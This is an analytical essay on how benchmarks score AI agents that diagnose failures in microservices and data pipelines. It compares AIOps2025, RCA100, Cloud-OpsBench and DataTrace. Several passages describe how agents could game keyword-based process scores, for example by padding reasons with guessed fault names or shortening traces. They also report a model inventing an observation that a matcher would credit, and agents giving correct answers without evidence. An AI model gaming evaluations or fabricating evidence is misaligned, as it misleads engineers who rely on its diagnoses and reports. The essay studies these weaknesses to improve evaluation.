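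Cai and colleagues designed the two process terms, efficiency and explainability, to constrain each other, and they do so beyond five steps. The dataset has 1,878 expected evidence points, an average of 4.7 per case. Adding a sixth step to every trace lowers efficiency by 1.8 points and raises explainability by at most 2.1 points, so it improves the total score only if the extra step finds new evidence at least 85% of the time. Below five steps, the terms don't constrain each other because adding a step doesn't lower efficiency.

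### Defences against gaming

An agent could try to match keywords by listing every measurement it can think of. To prevent this, the scorer cuts the reason after 20 words and each observation after 20 characters. The second limit is probably a misprint for 20 words, because one measurement name in the labels, "pod_network_receive_bytes", is 25 characters long and no observation could match it under the limit as written. *MicroRCA-Agent* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a report by one of the competing teams, also describes a prompt that asks for observations of at most 20 words.

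Even with a 20-word limit, an agent can fill its reason with guesses. Ten two-word fault names fit within the limit, the dataset has only 18 fault types, and the rules as described don't penalize wrong ones. A list of ten faults starting with "CPU overload, packet loss, disk full" would be useless to an engineer, but it could earn all 40 points for fault type.

The efficiency term has its own safeguard because L covers only the cases the agent located correctly. Otherwise, an agent could lower its average by submitting one-step traces for incidents it couldn't solve. However, the term doesn't depend on how many cases the agent located. An agent that found the right component in 4 of the 400 cases, with four steps in each, would earn 0.4 points for location and all 10 for efficiency.

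A trace's length may also have little to do with how long the agent investigated. In the system that Tang and colleagues built, programs first condense the telemetry, with help from a language model. The model then receives the summaries and a three-step template in a final prompt, and fills in the whole template in a single reply. An entry such as "LoadMetrics(cartservice)" looks like a tool call, but the model made no call while writing it. If the model kept to the template, the system got the full 10 points for efficiency, about a fifth of its final score of 50.71.

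Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis Method Based on Large Language Models*, tested four versions of another system on the same 400 cases. The share of correct components rose from 23.75% to 48.25%, while the average trace shrank from 6.2 steps to 3.4. Three versions averaged under five steps. If the traces for their correctly located cases were similarly short, all three would have had the same efficiency score, although the best located 48.25% of the faults and the worst 28.50%.

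### Mentioning evidence and using it

Both teams published their answer to the same incident, in which the copies of the shopping-cart service crashed. Both systems correctly named the cart service, but Zhou and colleagues' system attributed the failure to a response timeout, and Tang and colleagues' system attributed it to a complete loss of network connectivity. Neither mentioned a crash. Their traces still contain several of the expected terms, because a crashed service produces slow responses, refused connections and a drop in network traffic. An agent can therefore earn points for this evidence even if it draws the wrong conclusion from it.

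The model also invented part of the evidence in the second answer. One of the answer's three observations reports "connection refused" errors in the recorded calls from the frontend to the cart service, but Tang and colleagues say those call records were never in the model's input. "Connection refused" is one of the expected keywords, and by the published rules a hit in any observation counts. The model listed the same error again under the logs, so the invention may not have raised its score here, but the matcher would have credited it even without the log entry. In the first section's terms, explainability scores the written reasoning, not the inspected evidence. Checking the observations against the agent's queries would catch this sort of invention, at least for agents that make queries.

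A different mistake is to attach a real reading to the wrong component. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) checked for this in 640 trajectories by Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the bank incidents from OpenRCA. In 66% of them, the model supported its answer with a signal from another component. In one, it blamed a server named Tomcat01 for high memory use, citing a figure from a server named IG01. A matcher that checks only the measurement's name would give credit for this.

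In 68% of the trajectories, the final answer also departed from the model's own analysis of how the fault had spread. For example, the analysis would point to a problem further up the chain of calls, but the answer would name a server further down. Another language model, Claude Opus 5, made these judgements, and the researchers reviewed all of them. Qwen3-4B is far weaker than the best current models, so the rates don't apply to those. But the finding shows that a trace can cover the right evidence even when the answer isn't based on it. Here, the answer was usually based on whichever reading looked most extreme.

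Keyword scores can therefore be high when most answers are wrong. *UModel* (2026), which describes Alibaba Cloud's system for organising telemetry, includes an experiment with a similar metric. The total score gives a weight of 0.4 to fault type, 0.3 to location and 0.3 to a "reasoning score" that checks the agent's reasoning for expected keywords. With one set of tools, an agent that plans its steps in advance scored 11.3 out of 100 on type and 11.1 on location, and had a total of 24.38. Type and location contribute only 7.85 points, so the remaining 16.53 must come from keywords, which implies a reasoning score of about 55. That figure is approximate because the stated weights don't reproduce the totals in another of the paper's tables. Still, about two-thirds of this agent's total seems to have come from using the expected keywords.

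### RCA100: a typed chain with numbers attached

Each case in RCA100 has a reference chain of typed steps, starting with the cause, followed by one or two propagation steps, and ending with the impact. Of the 103 chains, 91 have three steps and 12 have four. The steps have 661 evidence checkpoints attached, about 6.4 per case, and nearly all of them set a numerical condition, such as a minimum number of errors. The agent has to match that condition, so it isn't enough to say that errors went up.

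The score is again a weighted sum:

Score = 100 × (0.4 × entity + 0.3 × fault type + 0.3 × process)

The entity score gives partial credit for naming a component next to the right one on the map. The fault type has to match one of 28 classes. The process score combines the share of the chain's nodes that the agent matched and the share of checkpoints that it hit, but Cai and colleagues don't state how.

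One published case begins when the payment service returns server errors. The reference chain is payment → checkout → PlaceOrder. PlaceOrder is the operation inside checkout that fails when a customer tries to buy something. The chain has five checkpoints: an error count and an error rate at payment, the same two at checkout, and an error count at PlaceOrder. The table shows how four diagnoses would score, assuming that the process score is the plain average of its two parts and that naming a neighbouring component earns half of the entity points.

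| Diagnosis, with the right fault type in each | Entity | Fault type | Process | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, with the full chain and all five checkpoints | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Payment → PlaceOrder, with their three checkpoints | 40 | 30 | 19 | 89 |
| Payment, with no chain or evidence | 40 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Checkout → PlaceOrder, with their three checkpoints | 20 | 30 | 19 | 69 |

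The last agent blamed a healthy service, yet it scores within a point of the agent that found the broken one. Slightly more generous partial credit would put it ahead. An engineer who wants to understand an incident might accept that, since checkout is at least a short step from payment. But if a program restarted whichever service the agent named, the last agent's answer would do nothing useful, while the other agent's might fix the shop.

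The nodes of this chain add less information than they seem to. The alert at the start of a case usually names an operation, so the agent probably knew about PlaceOrder from the question. The operation's full name, "checkout::PlaceOrder", also contains the second node, checkout. The remaining node, payment, is the root cause, which the entity score already rewards. An agent that guessed payment correctly could therefore fill in the chain without studying how the fault spread. The metric also counts matched nodes, and the description doesn't mention the direction of the links, so a chain with every arrow reversed might get the same score.

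That leaves the checkpoints to separate agents that investigated from those that didn't. In this case, all three error counts have the same minimum, 882, because each failed payment caused one failed order. An agent that looked up the figure for payment could therefore repeat it for the other two steps. The example gives the minimum error rate as 0, which any rate would satisfy, though the digits after the decimal point may have been lost. Other cases may well be stricter. Across the dataset, the most common checkpoints concern the number of requests and their average delay, which tend to differ between services.

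The process score also penalises valid routes that the experts didn't label, as any score based on a single reference chain does.

### Does a language model grade the chain?

Cai and colleagues describe both scoring protocols as deterministic, meaning the same answer always gets the same score. This seems right for AIOps2025. String matching is used to score the location and the evidence, and the embedding comparison for fault types is a fixed calculation for a given model and threshold.

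Cai and colleagues say that RCA100's entity and fault-type scores, which make up 70% of the total, are deterministic, with no LLM judge in "the bulk of the protocol". They don't say how the scorer handles the process score, which makes up the other 30%. A language model might be useful there, because the scorer may have to determine whether an agent's statement that "payment failed roughly nine hundred times" satisfies a condition of at least 882 errors.

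There is some indirect evidence that a language model plays a part in the scoring. *Alibaba Cloud Releases RCA Benchmark*, a promotional post by ObservabilityGuy, describes a larger Alibaba Cloud benchmark with the same four layers of labels and the same 40/30/30 weights. According to the post, deterministic calculation covers nearly 70% of the score, and the design "minimizes dependency" on review by language models, which suggests that some dependency remains. The post doesn't mention RCA100, and the competition may have used a different scorer, so the question is open. Anyone comparing process scores on RCA100 should first read the scoring code, which Cai and colleagues say they have released.

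### What the weights can change

A correct answer with no process credit earns 70 points on RCA100. On AIOps2025 it earns 80, or 90 if its traces are short, because efficiency counts as a process metric but requires no evidence. Including all of the expected evidence instead of none adds 10 points on AIOps2025, as much as locating the fault in another 25% of cases. A team with limited time would sensibly work on location first. On RCA100 the process score is worth as much as 75 percentage points of entity accuracy, so it could plausibly determine how teams with similar answers rank.

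We don't know whether it did. Cai and colleagues call the datasets "competition-validated", but they report only how many teams took part, not how the scores were distributed. Participation shows that the tasks were attractive and the format workable, but not that teams with more process points had better explanations, or even that the process points changed who won. The organisers could check whether they changed who won by ranking the teams again on the outcome terms alone. If the order barely changed, the process terms made little difference to the contest.

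The one team total mentioned so far is hard to interpret for the same reason. When Tang and colleagues reran their system without the request records, its score rose from 50.71 to 51.27, even though 43% of the AIOps2025 cases list request records among the expected evidence. The system may have lost points for evidence and gained more for better answers, or the records may never have helped with either. Four separate numbers would have shown which happened, but only the totals were published.

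Efficiency is the weakest of the process terms. It is scored by trace length, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge is only a proxy. Trace length leaves out how long the agent took, how much text the model processed and what the tool calls cost. These matter more to an on-call engineer waiting for an answer than the number of steps in the written summary.

Later users of the data can also leave out the process terms. Lee and colleagues trained on 241 of the AIOps2025 cases and tested on the other 159. They scored only the component, the fault type and the time, even though much of their paper is about models whose answers don't follow from their analysis.

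## Cloud-OpsBench: evidence requirements that allow several routes

RCA100 penalises valid but unlabelled routes, which is a common problem in evaluating agents. *DynSTEER* (2026), which describes a method for evaluating agents while they work, finds that most existing evaluators rely on a single reference path.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, tried to solve this for root cause analysis. Their benchmark specifies which facts an agent has to establish and accepts any tool result that establishes them. It contains 754 injected faults of 57 types in two applications, the web shop OnlineBoutique and the ticketing application TrainTicket. Both run on Kubernetes, software that places programs on a cluster of machines and routes traffic between those programs. Some faults are in the applications and others are in Kubernetes or its settings.

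An agent's answer gives only a component and a fault type, so there is no stated chain to score. The process metrics instead use the log of tool calls and their results. An agent therefore gets no credit for an invented observation, which the keyword matcher in AIOps2025 could credit.

### The same incident for every agent

Injecting the same fault twice doesn't reliably produce the same incident. The effect depends on how busy the application is, where Kubernetes has placed its programs and which requests are being retried. In a live benchmark such as *SREGym*, one agent may therefore get a more obvious version of a fault than another. Repeated runs reduce the problem, but each one requires resetting the system, warming it up and injecting the fault again.

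Wang and colleagues instead break a real cluster once per case, confirm that the fault had the intended effect, and save a snapshot of what the diagnostic tools can return. The snapshot combines the state of the cluster after that confirmation with the logs, events and measurements from the incident. Agents then query the snapshot through the same kinds of tools they would use on a live system, and the same query always returns the same response.

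The agents still have to decide what to query. In one TrainTicket case, the agent starts with only a report that payments are failing. It has to look up which services the payment service depends on, pick the order service from that list and request its logs, which show a database rejecting writes. An agent with a folder of all the logs could find the same lines by searching for errors, without knowing how the services are connected.

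An agent working from a snapshot also can't watch the system change, or restart a service to see whether that helps. Wang and colleagues left out faults that need a long history to diagnose, and kept only cases in which the snapshot contains the required evidence. The cases are therefore tidier than many real incidents, as are those in AIOps2025 and RCA100.

### Milestones and routes

Each case comes with an evidence graph. Its nodes are milestones, which are facts that matter to the diagnosis, such as "this service has nowhere to send its traffic". A completion formula uses AND to join milestones that the agent needs together and OR to separate alternative routes to the same conclusion. The graph also records prerequisites, which are milestones an agent should establish before others. Milestones with no prerequisite relation between them can come in any order.

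Annotators choose the milestones and write the formula. They then scan every recorded response from all twelve tools to find each output that shows a given fact. They can do this only because a snapshot is finite. An agent gets the same credit whether it reads a setting in a resource description or in a configuration file. The graph also allows for facts that need two outputs together.

There are four process metrics:

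- Milestone Coverage is how much of the completion formula the agent satisfied, with partial credit for an unfinished route.
- Evidence-Order Consistency is similar, but also requires the agent to have established each milestone's prerequisites first.
- Evidence Closure Rate is the share of cases in which the agent satisfied the whole formula.
- Evidence Efficiency is the share of the agent's tool calls that contributed evidence.

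The main outcome metric, joint accuracy, requires both the right component and the right fault type.

### A service that can't find its pods

One of the published cases involves a Kubernetes Service, which is a fixed address that passes traffic on to pods, the running copies of a program. A Service finds its pods by their labels. If its selector looks for the label "app=shipping_service" and the pods have the label "app=shippingservice", the Service has nowhere to send traffic, even though every pod is healthy. The completion formula for the case is:

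M1 AND [M4 OR (M2 AND M3)]

M1 is the fact that the Service has no endpoints, which are the addresses of pods that can receive its traffic. M2 is what the selector looks for, and M3 is the label the pods have. M4 is a direct view of the mismatch, such as a configuration file that contains both the selector and the label.

Suppose three agents all correctly answer that the selector doesn't match:

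| Agent | What it established | Milestone Coverage | Evidence complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No endpoints; the mismatch in one file | 1.00 | Yes |
| B | No endpoints; the selector; the pods' label | 1.00 | Yes |
| C | No endpoints; the selector | 0.75 | No |

Agents A and B took different routes, and both got full marks. Agent C never looked at the pods' label and got 0.75. That score is consistent with scoring an AND as the average of its parts and an OR as its best branch. The unfinished route (M2 AND M3) then scores 0.5, and averaging that with 1 for M1 gives 0.75. A plain count of the milestones on agent C's route would give two out of three, or 0.67.

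An agent that collects all the required evidence can still score lower if it collects it out of order. Suppose M1 is a prerequisite for M4, and an agent opens the configuration file on a hunch, sees the mismatch and only then checks the endpoints. Its Evidence-Order Consistency would be lower than agent A's, even though both have the same facts. Facts support a conclusion equally well in either order, so this metric is better read as a measure of how methodically the agent worked. Closure doesn't seem to depend on order, because one agent in the study had a closure rate of 0.83 and an order score of 0.76, which would be impossible if every closed case had to be in order.

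Agent C's omission also occurs in real runs. In an incident with the shipping service, an agent saw that the Service had no endpoints and that its selector was "app=shipping_service". It correctly reported a selector mismatch without retrieving the pods' label.

How much that matters is debatable. Kubernetes' official troubleshooting guide, *Debug Pods*, recommends listing the pods that match a Service's selector when its endpoints are missing. One reason to do so is that the endpoint list can also be empty when the selector is right but all the matching pods are failing their readiness checks, as *Lesson 70*, a Kubernetes tutorial, explains. On the other hand, an underscore in the selector of a service called "shippingservice" is a strong hint that the selector is wrong. The right label may also have been in a model's training data, since OnlineBoutique's code is public.

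### Right answers without the evidence

Wang and colleagues ran eleven models in the same simple agent loop, with up to 20 tool calls per case. Joint accuracy averaged 0.59 on OnlineBoutique (best 0.78) and 0.49 on TrainTicket (best 0.68). OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-14B were wrong in very different ways. The table breaks down their OnlineBoutique cases. Its whole-number percentages are calculated from the published closure rates, 0.39 for GPT-5 and 0.55 for Qwen3-14B.

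| Result on OnlineBoutique | GPT-5 | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, complete evidence | 35% | 33% |
| Correct answer, incomplete evidence | 33.1% | 9.2% |
| Wrong answer, complete evidence | 3.9% | 21.7% |
| Wrong answer, incomplete evidence | 28% | 36% |

GPT-5 has a joint accuracy of 0.68, but about half of its correct answers lack complete evidence. On TrainTicket, 29.4% of its cases are correct with incomplete evidence. Qwen3-14B is right much less often, but the two models give correct answers with complete evidence at nearly the same rate, so nearly all of GPT-5's lead in accuracy comes from correct answers with incomplete evidence.

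Closure alone would be a poor guide to choosing between GPT-5 and Qwen3-14B. It would rank Qwen3-14B well ahead, but Qwen3-14B averaged 14.18 tool calls per case to GPT-5's 5.56, so it had many more chances to find the required facts. About a quarter of Qwen3-14B's calls exactly repeated an earlier query, and its Evidence Efficiency was 0.32, half of GPT-5's 0.64.

But making more calls doesn't guarantee closure. Qwen3-8B made even more, 15.78 per case, but 45% of them were repeats and it closed only 19% of cases. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, closed 65% with 7.75 calls per case. In the better investigations, the agent went on to look for the evidence it still lacked.

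Averages can also hide most of the disagreement between the answer and the evidence. On OnlineBoutique, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy is about 8 percentage points higher than its closure, but the answer and the evidence disagree in almost 24% of cases. In 15.7% of cases, the answer is correct without complete evidence, and in another 8.0%, the evidence is complete but the answer is wrong. The difference between the averages is smaller because these two groups partly cancel out.

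### Missing evidence or a missing label?

A low closure rate could mean that the annotators overlooked valid routes. Searching the whole snapshot accounts for agents that find a listed fact with an unexpected tool, but not for agents that rely on a fact no annotator thought to make a milestone.

To find out how common this was, Wang and colleagues read a random sample of 100 runs by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B that had the right answer but incomplete evidence. They sorted them into three groups:

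- In 73%, the agent stopped at a telling log line or event without tracing it back to the faulty setting or resource.
- In 22%, the agent guessed from evidence that was also compatible with other faults.
- In 5%, the agent established the cause by a valid indirect route that the evidence graph lacked.

Crediting the 5% would raise the closure rates by less than 0.02. The sample is small, but the true share of valid unlabelled routes is unlikely to be much above 11%. At 11%, GPT-5's closure on OnlineBoutique would rise from 0.39 to about 0.43, still far below its accuracy. The share could differ between models, but missing labels of this kind don't explain the gap between closure and accuracy.

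The audit is less convincing about the 73%. Wang and colleagues judged the runs by the same standard they had used to write the graphs, which requires the agent to look directly at the faulty setting, resource or code. Someone who thinks a clear enough log line is sufficient would put some of the 73% in the group with valid routes. The audit therefore shows that the annotators rarely missed a route that met their standard, but not whether the standard is right.

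*DetourBench* (2026) notes that AgentBoard and CORE, two methods for evaluating agents, also accept several routes, but that people wrote their references, which establish only that the routes in them are acceptable. A route outside the references may be acceptable too.

Another option is to learn the routes from agents that succeeded. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that fix software bugs. For each task, they merged at least five successful runs into one graph, in which runs share a path until their steps differ. They scored other runs against this graph and on how methodically the agent moved from exploring the code to editing it to testing it. They classed 10.7% of 1,136 successful runs as "Lucky Passes", which had faults such as blind retries or no testing. Some models moved by as many as five places when ranked by this score instead of by success.

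This saves annotators from having to think of every route. But applying it naively to diagnosis would work badly, because the graph would include any shortcuts the successful runs took. About half of GPT-5's correct runs on OnlineBoutique lack complete evidence, so a graph merged from them would often include stopping at the log line as a valid route.

### When is a log line enough?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get the right answer from a prominent error or by eliminating alternatives. They give no closure for either because, they argue, someone has to check the faulty part directly before repairing it.

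This argument is strongest when the missing fact is also needed for the repair. In one TrainTicket case, a login service was configured to reach its database on port 34001. The agent saw refused connections, confirmed that the address was unreachable and correctly reported an invalid port. It never looked up the port that the database was using, 3306, so an engineer who received the diagnosis would have to look it up before fixing anything. In the shipping case, the engineer similarly needs the missing pod label to correct the selector.

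For supporting the diagnosis itself, the argument is weaker. Suppose that a clue identifies the cause correctly with probability p, and that one more check would reveal any mistake. The check is worth making if:

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong repair > cost of the check

If a wrong repair prolongs an outage by 30 minutes and a check takes one minute, the agent should stop checking only if it is at least 97% sure of its diagnosis. Some log lines probably justify that confidence. For example, a message that a container image doesn't exist leaves little else to investigate. Wang and colleagues themselves criticise agents that keep checking peripheral resources after seeing decisive errors like this.

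Other clues clearly aren't enough to identify the cause. In one case, the web shop's product catalogue had response times at the slow end rise from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, and the error logs were empty. The agent blamed an artificial delay in the code without opening the code. The code did contain an instruction to wait for three seconds, but an overloaded processor or a slow network could also have raised response times. The benchmark also makes such guesses easier than in practice by giving agents a list of the possible components and fault types.

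The published figures show roughly how risky it is to stop early. On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 answered correctly in about 90% of cases when it had complete evidence and 54% when it did not. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were about 61% and 20%. Some of this difference must come from harder incidents, which make both the evidence and the answer harder to get. Still, GPT-5's incomplete investigations as a group were far too unreliable to justify an automatic repair.

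These figures combine agents that stopped at a decisive log line with agents that found almost nothing. The audit can't separate the two because it covered only runs with correct answers. A better test would measure how often the answer was right across all runs that stopped at a particular kind of log line, including those with wrong answers. For example, if runs that stopped at "image not found" were right 99% of the time and runs that stopped at a jump in response time were right 50% of the time, the evidence graph should accept only the first as a complete route.

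Some results from other tasks suggest that requiring evidence improves answers. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) describes work by Roh and Han in which document-search agents often answered questions without reading the passages they had found. A rule that rejected such answers made the agents more accurate. For investigations, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) suggests that the agent should stop when it has a supported finding, or else name the next observation that would distinguish between the remaining explanations. This rule is more flexible than a fixed checklist or number of calls. Under it, the agent in the catalogue case could have reported a probable delay in the code and recommended reading that code.

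### Complete evidence and a wrong answer

Qwen3-14B had the opposite problem. It retrieved all the required facts but still gave the wrong answer in 21.7% of OnlineBoutique cases and 18.1% of TrainTicket cases. On OnlineBoutique, it was wrong in about 40% of the cases where it had all the required facts.

Some of these answers may be partly right, since joint accuracy gives no credit for the right component with the wrong fault type. Closure can also overstate what an agent knows, because it only requires that a tool returned the relevant fact. The agent may not have noticed or understood that fact, which might have been one line in a long configuration file.

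Wang and colleagues read a selection of failed runs from all kinds of faults to see how agents misused evidence. Some agents treated an empty list of endpoints as an absence of evidence, when it was the main clue. Others saw database errors in several services and blamed those services instead of the database they shared. Agents sometimes created misleading evidence themselves, for example by testing a connection on the wrong port, getting a genuine failure and treating it as part of the incident. The researchers chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how common each mistake is.

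*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) shows more precisely where the reasoning fails, using simulated biology. The researchers built networks of 20 invented genes, hid one fault in each and let seven models experiment on them. Because they could simulate every possible fault and experiment, they knew which experiments would distinguish the true fault from the other possible faults. In networks where such an experiment was possible, agents ran at least one before answering in 91% of sessions. They diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of those sessions, although they typically ran another 16 experiments after first seeing a distinguishing result.

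The researchers then gave the models complete records of earlier sessions, along with two candidate causes. When the records also included the result each cause would produce in every experiment, the models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time, so they could find and read the decisive result. When the models had to predict those results themselves, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out what the system would have done if a rival cause were true.

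The same weakness could explain some of Qwen3-14B's errors, though nobody has run this test on Cloud-OpsBench. An agent that sees slow responses at checkout has to consider how the telemetry would differ if the fault were in checkout itself or in the database. Otherwise, the same readings will seem to fit both explanations. The snapshots would suit the experiment well, because researchers could give a model the complete evidence for a case, with or without predictions of what each fault would look like in the telemetry.

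Successful repairs wouldn't reveal the problem either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 medium-difficulty networks to health but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. Changing a gene further down the network can compensate for a fault without removing it, much as restarting a service can temporarily hide a fault in its database.

Extra evidence can lead an agent away from a correct diagnosis. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 375 microservice failures with different sets of tools, including tools that recommend a root cause. In some runs, the agent received a correct recommendation but overrode it after consulting more data. More tools sometimes helped agents identify the type of fault but made them worse at locating it.

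### Changing the agent around the model

The eleven-model comparison used the same basic loop, called ReAct, for every model. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used only GLM-5.1 and varied how the agent organised its work, with a limit of 50 tool calls instead of 20. Plan-and-Execute adds a planner that sets subgoals, and Reflection adds a step that checks the proposed diagnosis against the evidence. Codex and OpenCode are programs built for coding agents, and the researchers connected them to the diagnostic tools. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines the cost.

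| Agent | OnlineBoutique: accuracy / closure | Thousand tokens per case | TrainTicket: accuracy / closure | Thousand tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.81 / 0.68 | 55 | 0.55 / 0.38 | 129 |
| Plan-and-Execute | 0.76 / 0.64 | 60 | 0.62 / 0.50 | 127 |
| Reflection | 0.84 / 0.68 | 77 | 0.57 / 0.36 | 231 |
| Codex | 0.86 / 0.83 | 126 | 0.67 / 0.81 | 205 |
| OpenCode | 0.84 / 0.81 | 106 | 0.63 / 0.71 | 361 |

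On TrainTicket, Codex closed more than twice as many cases as ReAct, but its accuracy was only 12 percentage points higher. Codex's closure rate exceeds its accuracy by 14 points, so at least 14% of its cases have complete evidence and a wrong answer. ReAct has the opposite gap, with at least 17% of its cases correct despite incomplete evidence. Codex therefore collected much of the evidence that ReAct missed, and its remaining errors were more often failures to interpret the evidence.

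Codex used more tokens to gather the extra evidence, about 2.3 times as many as ReAct on OnlineBoutique and 1.6 times as many on TrainTicket. On TrainTicket, that is roughly 180,000 extra tokens for each additional closed case and 630,000 for each additional correct answer. An engineer who only wants the name of the broken component might not find that worthwhile, but one who has to approve a repair might, because a closed case already contains the facts needed to check it.

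Using more tokens didn't reliably help. OpenCode used 76% more tokens than Codex on TrainTicket and did worse on both measures. Reflection used 78% more than ReAct there and closed slightly fewer cases, even though its review step is meant to compare the diagnosis with the evidence. The experiment doesn't show which features of Codex made the difference, since the programs also differ in how they manage context and how long they keep investigating.

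Examples of past investigations had less consistent effects. Wang and colleagues gave three models examples of successful GPT-5 runs on incidents with similar symptoms. On OnlineBoutique, average accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.79 and closure from 0.62 to 0.75. On TrainTicket, closure rose from 0.40 to 0.46, but accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.56. If "successful" means only that the answer was right, many of these examples would have been investigations that stopped early. An easy follow-up experiment would be to keep only the examples with complete evidence.

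## DataTrace: measuring unsupported correct answers

Cloud-OpsBench needs annotators to decide which facts matter in each case. Data pipelines make most of that work unnecessary. A data pipeline is a series of programs that turn raw records into the tables and dashboards a company uses. The code for each table lists the tables it reads from, so a program can work out the route a fault could take without a person drawing it. *DataTrace* builds a benchmark on this idea and uses it to measure how often agents name the right root cause without inspecting the evidence for it.

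Pipelines also need this kind of check more than most systems because they can fail without raising an error. For example, *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) points out that if a column's unit of measurement changes, the prediction models that read it will keep running but become inaccurate. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026) argues that these silent errors are the ones that matter, since they surface only after someone has used the data. An agent needs the lineage, the record of which data feeds which, to trace these errors to their source, and *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) treats it as central to diagnosis.

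### A reference path from the pipeline's code

*DataTrace* represents each pipeline as a graph. The nodes are objects such as tables, columns, tests, logs and incident reports, and the edges are relations between them, such as one table depending on another. A program extracts the edges from the database's catalogue and the code that builds each table.

To make a task, the researchers take a working pipeline and break one object in one of 21 ways, such as renaming a column or joining two tables on the wrong key. They rerun the pipeline and record what goes wrong. The injected fault is the root cause, and the route through the graph between the symptom and that cause is the reference path. They keep a task only if the symptom is reproducible, the cause is findable and the path isn't trivial. In the main pool, 448 of 544 generated tasks passed.

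This depends on the program extracting the right edges. To check the edges between columns, the researchers changed one source column at a time, reran the real queries and noted which output columns changed. All 904 edges the program had found were real, but it had missed 54. This is stronger evidence than microservice benchmarks have for the middle of their chains, which they infer from telemetry. But it shows only that a fault could travel along the path, and doesn't establish whether an agent has to inspect every object on the path to justify its answer.

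### The metrics

Write V for the set of objects the agent inspected, according to the tool log, and P for the reference path. Then:

Evidence recall = |V ∩ P| ÷ |P|

Evidence precision = |V ∩ P| ÷ |V|

Evidence F1 = harmonic mean of evidence recall and evidence precision

Evidence recall is another name for evidence coverage. A correct answer with a recall below 0.5 is an unsupported correct answer, which the paper calls a lucky guess. Two summary figures follow from this flag:

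Conditional unsupported rate = unsupported correct answers ÷ all correct answers

Grounded accuracy = accuracy × (1 − conditional unsupported rate)

There is also a metric for the agent's reasoning:

Reasoning recall = reference steps that the agent performed and justified ÷ all reference steps

An LLM judge decides whether the agent justified each step. Two judge models graded the same trajectories and gave almost identical average scores, 0.679 and 0.687, but they agreed only modestly beyond chance on individual trajectories, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.33. Reasoning recall may therefore be usable for comparing groups of runs, but it is a poor measure of any single run.

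The definition of a correct answer is unclear. The main formula requires the agent to name only the right object, but an appendix also requires the right type of fault. The object is usually harder to name. In one set of runs where the fault was missing values, agents named the right type 93% of the time and the right object only 6% of the time.

Scoring the repair instead of the diagnosis would avoid this ambiguity, but it would reward agents that haven't diagnosed anything. The researchers tried a few automatic patches that fill in missing values or delete duplicates without looking for a cause. The patches restored the correct output in 51% of the 53 tasks where the check could detect the fault, but located the fault in only 6%.

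### The stale exchange rate

The paper's running example is a company that converts its payments into US dollars. A mistake shifts the dates in the exchange-rate table, so the pipeline uses the previous day's rates. The dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, and no test fails. The causal chain is exchange rates → payments → revenue → dashboard figure. The reference path contains the first three objects but not the dashboard figure, which is the symptom.

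The table shows six agents that all correctly blame the exchange rates.

| Objects inspected | Recall | Precision | F1 | Counts as supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard figure, revenue, payments, exchange rates | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Dashboard figure, build log, revenue | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | No |
| Dashboard figure, build log | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | No |
| Dashboard figure, exchange rates | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | No |
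| Dashboard figure, revenue, payments | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Twenty objects, including all three on the path | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 | Yes |

The paper assigns a recall of one third to an agent that read only the dashboard figure and the build log. Neither is in the listed path, so the formula gives zero. An agent that also opened the revenue table would get one third. Both agents count as unsupported, so the error doesn't affect the point of the example.

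The flag gives strange results for two of the other agents because recall gives every object on the path equal weight. One agent went straight from the dashboard to the exchange rates, where it could see that the dates were wrong. That is the most important evidence in the case, but the agent counts as unsupported because it opened only one of the three objects. Another agent counts as supported because it opened revenue and payments, even though it never looked at the table it blamed. Requiring agents to inspect the root cause as well as half of the path would fix the second problem but not the first.

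It is also unclear what counts as inspecting an object. The paper's supported agent inspects the exchange rates and payments, "traces lineage", and gets full recall. It seems to get credit for the revenue table without reading its contents, because the table's name appeared in the lineage.

### Results on the frozen board

The main comparison uses a fixed set of 64 tasks called the frozen board. It covers 13 of the benchmark's 83 environments and nine of its fault types. Seven models that the paper classes as proprietary attempted every task twice, for 896 episodes of up to 22 tool calls each. The prompt listed the pipeline's tables and the possible fault types, and included an instruction to base the diagnosis on objects the agent had inspected.

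| Model | Accuracy | Grounded accuracy | Unsupported share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.688 | 0.586 | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.641 | 0.531 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.633 | 0.523 | 17% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.492 | 0.398 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.414 | 0.344 | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.305 | 0.234 | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.195 | 0.164 | 16% |

Average accuracy was 48%. Requiring evidence lowered every score but left the ranking unchanged, so a company choosing between these models would have made the same choice on accuracy alone. The requirement matters more to someone deciding how far to trust an answer, because 75 of the 431 correct answers, about one in six, lacked the required evidence.

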